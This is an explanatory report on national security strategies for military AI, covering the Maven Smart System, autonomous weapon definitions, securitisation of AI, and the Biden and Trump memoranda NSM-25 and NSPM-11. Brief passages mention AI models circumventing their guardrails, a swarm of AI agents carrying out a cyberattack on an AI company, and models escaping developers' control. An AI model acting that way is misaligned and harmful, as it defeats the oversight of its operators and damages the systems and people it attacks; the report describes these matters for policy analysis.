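# National Security Strategies for AI and the Military Race Between Great Powers

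## What military AI is and who decides on it

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces and intelligence agencies use for work that once needed human judgement, such as spotting a vehicle in a video, ranking possible targets or steering a drone. Two kinds of model do most of this work. Computer-vision models learn from labelled images to find the same kinds of object in new ones. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text and code, and can then answer questions, summarise documents, write software and, when engineers connect them to other programs, carry out multi-step tasks. Frontier models are the best general-purpose models at a given time, and compute is the chips and data centres that train and run them.

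Most service members who use AI do so through a map display or a chatbot, although weapons that choose their own targets get most of the public attention.

### What armed forces use it for

The best-known map display is the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports on one map, where computer-vision models mark possible targets. A user can pick a target, compare the aircraft or other weapons able to hit it, order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Soldiers call this sequence, from finding a target to assessing the strike, the kill chain. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning that it sorts data and proposes options, and people decide.

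CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, gives a detailed public account of the system, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents. According to an assessment it quotes, an Army corps using Maven with about 20 people in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Exercises are easier than war, so the comparison is rough. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones.

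Militaries first wanted AI for intelligence analysis, because cameras record far more than people can watch. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. Maven's vision models go through such footage and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, and analysts then check the labels.

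An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Weapons that meet this definition existed before modern AI. The Patriot air-defence battery, in service since the 1980s, has an automatic mode in which its computer classifies incoming objects and launches interceptors at the hostile ones, while the crew watch and can step in. Many people would not call a Patriot an AI weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what the term "autonomous weapon" means. This disagreement affects any promise not to build such weapons, because the promise covers only the weapons included in its definition.

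In cyber operations, software looks for weaknesses in other software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Competing programs searched widely used open-source code for flaws and wrote fixes without human help. An attacker can use the same techniques to find flaws to exploit. Armed forces publish little about their offensive work, so most public examples are defensive, like this one.

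Logistics gets less attention but may matter more in a long war. After citing the 13,000 strikes, Stanley asked whether the Pentagon had the supply chains to sustain that pace for months or years. He told Harper's conference audience that the department was "not good at" connecting its supply data. His office wants to trace parts and munitions back to the factory so that planners can see today what a 180-day fight would need. Maven already supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*.

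The Pentagon also uses AI for office work. Its GenAI.mil website gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. CDAO's *Organization*, a web page of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, reports that 1 million people have used the site and entered nearly 40 million prompts. That is about 40 prompts per person, so many of them have probably only tried it. More specialised uses are following. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a trial of AI for handling classified material. Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the department introduced procedures for writing software with AI.

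### Why it differs from earlier military technology

During the Cold War, governments paid for many of the decisive military technologies, and civilian versions such as nuclear power, satellite navigation and the internet followed later. With AI, the order is mostly reversed, and armed forces adapt frontier models that private companies build for civilian customers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's current order on the subject, makes commercial and open-source models the default and reserves in-house development for cases where security or the mission rules them out. It also refers to "closing the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what national security staff can use, which suggests that the public may have had better models than intelligence analysts did.

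The same model can therefore serve both civilian and military users. Anthropic sells Claude to businesses and the public, and Claude has also supplied the language functions inside Maven on classified networks. AI companies attach usage policies to their products, whereas a maker of fighter jets does not normally tell an air force which missions it may fly. In 2026, a dispute over such limits led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Other countries' forces can also use civilian models, most easily when developers publish a model's files for anyone to download.

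Software also spreads more easily than hardware. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing compared with training it, and an improved version can reach every user overnight, whereas replacing a fleet of aircraft takes decades. Rivals can also copy a model by stealing its files or by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. The White House memorandum directs the Pentagon and other agencies to help willing companies guard against both.

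Military networks reduce this speed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that fitting a new model into classified systems takes "a lot of work". CSIS quotes him to explain why the department had come to depend on one supplier. Hardware is also a constraint. James Mazol, a senior research official, said at the conference Harper covered that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. The Pentagon has asked Congress for money to build secure ones.

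### Who decides in the United States

The president issues orders on military AI, and they apply well beyond the Pentagon. The White House addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, and it uses "national security enterprise" to mean the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems. Two of those agencies come up repeatedly in the history of military AI: the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications and protects government networks, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and ran part of Maven for some years. Congress writes the laws and approves the funding, led by the armed services committees of the House and Senate.

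Since September 2025 the Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary title under an executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Its services, such as the Army and Navy, recruit, train and equip forces. The combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a function, direct those forces in operations. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

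The Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO, works to get data tools and AI into use across the department. The Pentagon formed it in late 2021 by merging the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center with several smaller bodies, according to MeriTalk. At first its head reported to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. In August 2025 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael holds. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* describes the resulting group, which also includes DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms.

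Some analysts warned that the move could bury AI inside a larger organisation. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had let the office work faster. He is not a neutral source, but later events support his view. In March 2026 Feinberg put the office in charge of the Maven Smart System, the most widely used AI product in American military operations. Maven has since passed 100,000 users, up from about 20,000 in May 2025.

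Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for drones and other uncrewed weapons in the summer of 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), which was still taking shape in December. Tucker (2026), in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*, notes that the command does not start from scratch.

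### What the documents are and how far they bind

The National Defense Authorization Act is the strongest of the documents because it is a statute. By 2025, Congress had passed one for 64 fiscal years in a row. The act sets defence policy, imposes restrictions and authorises spending, but it does not provide money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Congress must do that through a separate appropriations act, so a programme can be fully authorised and still have no funds. The president and the Pentagon must obey the act's provisions until they lapse or Congress changes them. Both chambers' committee drafts of the 2026 act directed the defence secretary to bring in commercial AI and set up teams to assess models, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026). By mid-October 2026, the full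 House had passed its version of the 2027 act and the Senate committee had approved its own. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

A presidential memorandum is an order to the executive branch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, it may have the force of law if the president issues it under a power granted by the Constitution or a statute. It stays in force when a new president takes office, but that president can revoke it. NSPM-11, for example, replaced President Biden's memorandum NSM-25. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) adds that when an order rests on a statute, Congress can change the statute or withhold funds, but it may have no power to repeal an order that rests on the president's own constitutional authority. Many national security directives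 stay secret for years. NSPM-11 is public, though it calls for a classified annex. Like most such orders, it gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

A directive is the Pentagon's most formal kind of standing rule. It sets policy and assigns responsibilities across the department, leaving detailed procedures to lesser documents. The most important one for military AI is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Under the Department of War's *DoW Instruction 5025.01* (2026), only the secretary or deputy secretary may approve a directive on a subject of this kind, and the inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, must have a chance to comment first. A directive binds the armed forces, but it is not a law, and the secretary can rewrite it.

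The secretary or deputy can also skip this process and set policy by signed memorandum. The 2025 move of the CDAO, the 2026 decision on Maven and the new drone manager all came about by memo. This method is fast, but a successor could undo the results just as quickly.

A department strategy, such as the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, states aims and priorities. Parts of it may be orders that give a named official a deadline and a budget, but a general goal such as becoming "AI-first" does not require anyone to take any specific action.

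NATO's strategies have even less legal force. The allies adopt them by consensus, and each government then applies them to its own forces. A member that ignores one risks embarrassment and trouble working with its allies, but faces no court or penalty.

### Timeline, 2017 to December 2026

- April 2017: The Pentagon founds Project Maven to bring AI to its forces.
- July 2017: China's State Council publishes the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.
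- 2018: Google withdraws from Project Maven after employees protest, and Palantir steps in.
- October 2021: NATO adopts its first AI strategy, including six Principles of Responsible Use.
- Late 2021: The Pentagon forms the CDAO.
- January 2023: The Pentagon reissues Directive 3000.09.
- May 2024: Palantir wins a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, as Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reports.
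- October 2024: President Biden signs NSM-25.
- November 2024: Palantir and Anthropic announce a partnership to put Claude on classified networks.
- 25 March 2025: NATO completes the purchase of its own version of Maven, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Project Maven*.
- 14 August 2025: The deputy secretary moves the CDAO under research and engineering, with immediate effect, as CDAO (2025) announces.
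- 5 September 2025: President Trump gives the Pentagon the secondary title "Department of War".
- January 2026: The Pentagon issues a new AI strategy.
- Early 2026: The United States goes to war with Iran and uses Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.
- 9 March 2026: The deputy secretary orders that Maven become a permanent budget programme.
- 5 June 2026: President Trump issues NSPM-11, which rescinds NSM-25.
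- 30 September 2026: Hegseth announces the Autonomous Warfare Command.
- October 2026: The Marine Corps opens Maven to all its commands, as Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports.
- 2 December 2026: Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reveals the timetable for setting up the new command.

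## How governments turn AI into a national-security matter

Governments still leave many uses of AI to the ministries that handle trade, science and consumer protection. When they call AI a matter of national security, they gain more freedom to spend money on it, keep work on it secret and decide who may buy it. Political scientists call this change of status securitisation.

### From a named threat to an exceptional measure

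Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that no issue is inherently a security issue. An issue becomes one when someone with authority, usually an official, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, most often the state, and an audience accepts the claim. If the audience rejects it, the official has only attempted to make the issue a security matter. The audience may be a parliament, the public or just the few people whose cooperation the official needs. Its acceptance lets the official take measures it would have refused in ordinary times.

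Events in the United States in 2026 show how a government can turn AI into a national-security matter. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in existing code that hackers could use to break into computers. Anthropic and the Trump administration first tried to restrict access to Mythos, but experts soon saw that other companies, including some in China, had similar models or would soon have them (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). On 2 June President Trump signed an order that lets the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" and set up a channel for developers to submit them for government review before release. Software companies do not ordinarily show their products to an intelligence agency before selling them. The government also placed export controls on Mythos and a sibling model,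 Fable, and later lifted them, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. OpenAI had to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages because of government concerns.

In this case, a company drew attention to the threat and officials took up the issue. The most important audience was a handful of developers, because the review is voluntary and works only if they take part.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) uses the theory to explain why audiences accept such claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. It argues that claims about abstract threats meet little resistance because hardly anyone has direct experience that contradicts them, and that an existing rivalry between states makes audiences more willing to believe them. This explanation seems plausible for AGI but fits chatbots less well, since hundreds of millions of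 people use them and have opinions about them.

The theory explains how a claim about a threat wins acceptance but not whether the claim is true, so a sensible response to a real danger and a panic can look the same. It also concentrates on dramatic declarations. Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, pointed out that much security policy grows through office routine, without a declared emergency. Maven, for example, spread largely through contracts, memos and software accounts. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, add that the theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but offers little insight into what governments then do with it. They explain that through the habits each country's institutions already had.

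### Three frames and what each one permits

Officials who call AI a security matter may have quite different threats in mind, and the measures they can justify depend on which threat they name.

One threat is that a rival's armed forces will make better use of AI. In NSPM-11, his memorandum of June 2026, President Trump accordingly told national security agencies to speed up adoption by "identifying mission areas where AI can enhance operational effectiveness" (quoted in Klare). Treating AI as a military matter helps justify bigger budgets. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It also helps justify secrecy about private work as well as the government's own. The memorandum's protection of frontier models against foreign adversaries extends to the data centres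 behind them, although private companies own most of the models and data centres, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

A second frame treats AI as economic and technological power. Governments fear that another country's industry will overtake their own, or that they will come to depend on foreign suppliers. Trump's executive order of January 2025 makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). This aim can justify opposite trade policies. The government could restrict exports of advanced chips to keep rivals behind, as the Biden administration did from October 2022, or help American firms sell more abroad so that "the world runs on the American technology stack", as Trump's adviser David Sacks put it.

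Framing AI in economic terms also works against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security "create a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Trump's record partly supports this. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among his achievements the removal of President Biden's AI policies and a plan to find and remove "onerous regulations". But the argument can be resisted, since the same administration introduced the review of frontier models.

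The third frame presents AI itself as the danger, whoever owns it. A model might help a criminal attack a power grid or a terrorist make a biological weapon, or it might escape its developers' control. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) warned that irresponsible use of AI could "pose risks to national security". Governments can use this frame to justify testing AI models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. Using a wartime industrial power on a civilian product comes close to the exceptional measure that the theory describes. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

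The danger frame gives governments a reason to delay some releases, while the other two usually give them reasons to hurry. Governments nevertheless combine them. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, created the review of frontier models, yet it opens with the statement that the United States "continues to lead the world" in AI.

### The United States from 2021 to mid-2026

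The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence shaped much of current American policy. Congress created it in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that the country was not ready and that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, the commission's main requests were five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The ties and controls followed, but spending rose by much less than it had wanted. Some of the commission's people also went on to make policy, including Jason Matheny, who moved to the White House and helped lay the groundwork for the chip controls.

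Biden's officials used all three frames. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some of them came to believe that AGI was near and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting lead. Biden's October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, combined this concern about rivals with rules on testing and using AI.

Trump's administration at first emphasized economic power. Its July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, declared the country "in a race to achieve global dominance". Klare describes the administration's approach as hands-off, on the theory that companies would win the race if the government stayed out of their way. The plan still treated AI as a potential danger and called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 returned to the economic theme and listed among the country's core interests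 that American technology and standards should lead the world in AI and a few other fields.

Mythos, reports of AI models circumventing their guardrails, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over the military use of Claude then pushed the administration towards more oversight. Klare calls the result "a more cautious, custodial stance". Part of that caution is directed at suppliers, since the June memorandum lets the government end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. This provision preserves the government's freedom to use AI at least as much as it shields people from the technology.

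### Britain, China and the European Union

The UK handles AI as a security risk and as a military tool in separate institutions. It founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when it also narrowed the range of harms the institute would focus on. The institute kept its work on dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 covers the military side. It proposed building a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027, and reserving a tenth of the equipment budget for novel technologies. The institute sits in the science ministry and the review came from the defence ministry, so Britain can pursue both approaches without one office having to reconcile them.

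China starts from a much wider idea of security. In 2014 Xi Jinping set out a "holistic" concept of national security that covered eleven fields, from the armed forces to culture. Its foundation was political security, which means above all the Communist Party's hold on power. Official lists later added AI and data. Securitisation theory fits China poorly because officials don't need to move AI out of ordinary politics when security already covers nearly everything.

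Guo and Zhang looked for these differences in the vocabulary of official texts from the EU, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They recorded which terms tended to occur within 15 words of each other, drew a network from the results and measured which terms had the most and the strongest connections. In the Chinese texts, the best-connected term was *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and it was most closely tied to "stability". In the American texts, "safety" was closest to engineering terms such as "robustness" and "reliability". The EU network centred on the legal category "high risk" and on "conformity assessment", the procedure by which a maker shows that a product meets the rules.

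The study gives good reason to doubt that governments which sign a joint statement on "AI safety" mean the same thing by the term. It is weaker evidence about defence, because the texts include civilian rules such as the EU's AI Act. The American texts also include Biden's 2023 order, which no longer applies. The study's larger claim, that the three are governing different objects altogether, seems too strong to rest on word patterns, particularly as the texts differ in kind and a statute naturally contains more about procedure than a strategy does.

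The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the act's preamble adds that international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. A company that also sells such a system to a police force or a bank must follow the act for that use. The exemption leaves some of the most dangerous applications of AI outside the EU's most detailed AI rules. Its defenders can argue that the EU had little power to do otherwise and that product-certification rules are poorly suited to armies.

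### The American turn of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of AI companies tried to identify a threat themselves. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

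Trump rejected this two days later. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he wrote that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. The executives' attempt at securitisation had failed to persuade the person whose agreement they most needed, and he presented a different threat, that restraint would hand the lead to China. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, shows that Trump's allies had already been trying to discredit such warnings. Sacks had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

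On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them. The same day, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".

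The order uses "Super Intelligence" more broadly than the AI industry, where superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities in nearly every field. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order adopts the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Under that definition, software that draws a yellow box around a truck in a drone video counts as Super Intelligence. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

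Agencies have mostly complied, though some use both terms on the same web page. The governor of California ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Congressman Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would too. The terminology matters when comparing policies, because a call to ban superintelligence and an order to promote Super Intelligence may concern different systems.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), as well as Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group answers to Trump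 and his chief of staff. Its stated purpose, to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, is framed mostly in terms of economic power, but Trump chose the head of the intelligence agencies to run it.

Trump's own tone softened as well. In early November, Reuters quoted him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. In early December he said of the technology that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful", according to Giella. But the law has changed less than his tone. The accord and the review of frontier models that he ordered in June, before he called the danger a hoax, are both voluntary.

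### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the language of an AI race could do harm even if no race existed. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the idea of a US–Chinese race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He fears that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because Chinese leaders may conclude that they must race if American leaders announce that they are racing for dominance. Talk of a race also makes anyone who proposes caution at home appear to be helping the other side.

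An article in Transformer by one of his co-authors sets out the evidence, some of which concerns motive. Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's submission for the 2025 Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Such a motive is a reason to check a claim, though it does not make the claim false.

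The article's stronger evidence comes from China's own policies. The government's "AI+" initiative, its fullest plan for the technology, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI, but only cautiously. Beijing has also made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a state-led sprint to AGI would require. The article offers one anecdote about the harm the rhetoric does. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American plan's opening line, which describes a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

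Those who defend the language reply that rivals' programmes are real, whatever Americans call them. In an article that Klare cites, Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, wrote that Beijing "is already racing to build and acquire" capabilities like those of Mythos. China's armed forces also have AI programmes, so a government would have to plan for competition even if it refused to speak of it. The order of events also partly supports their case, because American alarm dates from 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

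The critics have good evidence that American officials overstated China's pursuit of AGI, and their opponents have good evidence that China is building military and cyber tools. Neither shows whether the rhetoric itself speeds up the rivalry. The Shanghai remark suggests that such rhetoric can weaken advocates of restraint in the other country, but it is one person's account. A firmer answer would need records of how Chinese officials reached their decisions.

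## The two US presidential memoranda on AI

American presidents have twice issued a public memorandum telling the national security agencies how to handle AI. President Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, and President Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Both presidents wanted the agencies to adopt AI quickly, but they disagreed about who should check it, which uses to forbid, and how much control its makers should keep once the government depends on it.

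### NSM-25 and its framework

Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered AI across the economy and called for a separate memorandum on national security, which became NSM-25. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called NSM-25 the "first-ever strategy for harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI" in national security (Stars and Stripes, 2024).

According to the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), the United States should lead the world in developing safe AI, use powerful AI for national security with safeguards, and help build international rules. Biden warned that the country risked losing ground to strategic competitors if the government failed to act "with responsible speed". He also ordered simpler procurement and made it a national security priority to let skilled foreign AI researchers into the country.

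The memorandum assigned the testing of new frontier models to a civilian body, the AI Safety Institute. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that mostly writes technical standards. Participation was voluntary for developers. Within 180 days, the institute was to test at least two models before their public release to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or carry out malicious acts without human direction. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests of cyber abilities, and the Energy Department, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, would test for nuclear and radiological risks.

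These tests were meant to find out what a criminal or a hostile state could do with a model. An agency that wanted to use a model in its own work had to test it separately, without the institute's involvement.

Biden also promised AI companies help against foreign spies. Intelligence officials were to identify weak points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways a foreign power could exploit them. The government committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would reveal how a company trains its models. The memorandum treats a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, as something that would let a thief avoid most of the cost of building the model.

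The rules for the agencies' own use of AI were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It applied to national security systems, the government computers used for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. Among other things, it prohibited agencies from using AI to:

- track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
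- infer a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike, unless the agency had rigorously tested the system and trained staff oversaw it
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status, including asylum
- remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Some of the prohibitions added little. One barred agencies from "unlawfully" suppressing free speech, which was already illegal. The rules on biometrics and casualty estimates were more useful because they specified what was prohibited without relying on another law to define it.

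Other uses were "high impact", and agencies could pursue them only with safeguards. For example, an intelligence agency that wanted a model to help decide who belonged on a list of suspected terrorists had to write down the expected benefits and the ways the system might fail, check the data, and test the system in realistic conditions. The agency also had to train the system's users, partly to stop them trusting the model too readily. Where practicable, someone outside the development team had to review the system. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency should not use it. Agencies could waive these safeguards for critical missions. The framework left AI in autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

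Biden left office 88 days after signing NSM-25, when only the tasks with 30- and 45-day deadlines were due. The institute's first tests and the safeguards for high-impact uses were not due until April 2025. By then Trump had revoked the executive order behind them, though he left NSM-25 formally in force until June 2026. The memorandum is therefore better evidence of what Biden's officials wanted than of what the agencies did.

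### What NSPM-11 orders

In his memorandum's purpose clause, Trump promises that the United States will maintain "technical overmatch against our adversaries and strategic competitors". Overmatch is a military term for an advantage so large that an opponent cannot counter it. This is a more demanding goal than keeping up or deterring an attack, because the United States would fail to meet it if a rival merely drew level. Trump blames "previous administrations" for "undue bureaucracy" and for dependence on single suppliers, and accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight.

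The policy itself, in the text the White House published, has four pillars:

- **Adoption:** Agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** Agencies should start from commercial or open-source products, buy from large and small suppliers, and share the results with one another.
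- **Assurance:** AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them and protect them from attack.
- **Accountability:** Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads remain responsible at every level.

The memorandum defines the four qualities that assurance requires. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps working when conditions change, even in ways its designers did not plan for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues its assigned objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary.

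For example, a program that searches drone video is steerable if its operators can get it to look for military trucks and ignore civilian ones. It is controllable if someone can see that it has started marking ambulances and can stop it. Controllability does not require a person to approve each action in advance, so a weapon that picks its own targets could meet the definition if its crew can watch it and intervene in time. The memorandum sets no minimum score for any of these qualities.

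### Control over suppliers

The assurance pillar also limits what suppliers can do. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on. No one may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) connects the memorandum to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly describes the clause as an attempt to stop vendors from interrupting or altering their services during national security missions.

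This duty is hard to meet in full. A contract can forbid a company to switch off its model, but the company can still do so while the model runs on the company's servers. To remove that ability, the government would have to run a copy on machines it controls, and it would still need the company for repairs and new versions. It is also unclear whether a company is preventing the use of its model if the model's training makes it refuse certain tasks. The government could argue that it is, and the company could answer that the model works as sold.

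Companies that resist may lose government business. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. This applies even if the company is only a subcontractor. The government can terminate for default, meaning the supplier broke its obligations, or for convenience, meaning the government no longer wants the contract.

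The order does not define "pattern" or specify how many incidents make one. Since the pillars also cover ideological bias, a company could presumably lose its contracts over its model's political slant as well as over an attempt to switch the model off. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell, predicts that officials will turn the pillars into contract requirements. Suppliers would then at least know what they must do.

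Under Trump's policy, an agency head may use a waiver of up to one year to keep a supplier that the policy would otherwise exclude, for instance for an urgent operation or for sharing intelligence about threats. The head must personally report each waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Biden's waivers, by contrast, allowed an agency to skip a safeguard.

### The deadlines and what came of them

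Trump gave officials 90 days for some tasks and 120 for others.

| Due in 2026 | Task | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, then review it every year | Defense secretary |
| 3 September | Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office |
| 3 September | Draw up a roadmap for compute, including secure facilities and an AI test range | President's science adviser and the budget office |
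| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | No official named |
| 3 October | Speed up the purchase of leading models from several vendors | Defense secretary and intelligence chiefs |
| 3 October | Form partnerships with willing companies to protect their models from theft | Defense and energy secretaries, director of national intelligence and NSA |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Defense secretary, through the NSA, and director of national intelligence |
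| 3 October | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Federal personnel office |

Further tasks due on 3 October include a training curriculum, a strategy for managing AI risks and a way for agencies to exchange data and models.

By early December 2026, there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the new weapons directive, or that the committee and the budget office had issued the governance policy. Both were then three months late, unless officials had finished them privately. The existing directive, last reissued in 2023, stays in force until a new one replaces it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that NSPM-11 puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time since the Pentagon introduced it in 2012, and this was the first deadline in that cycle.

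It is unclear whether officials met the other deadlines. A classified annex could exist without anyone outside government knowing. White House officials review the test methods before publication, so the agencies could have submitted them on time without the public seeing them.

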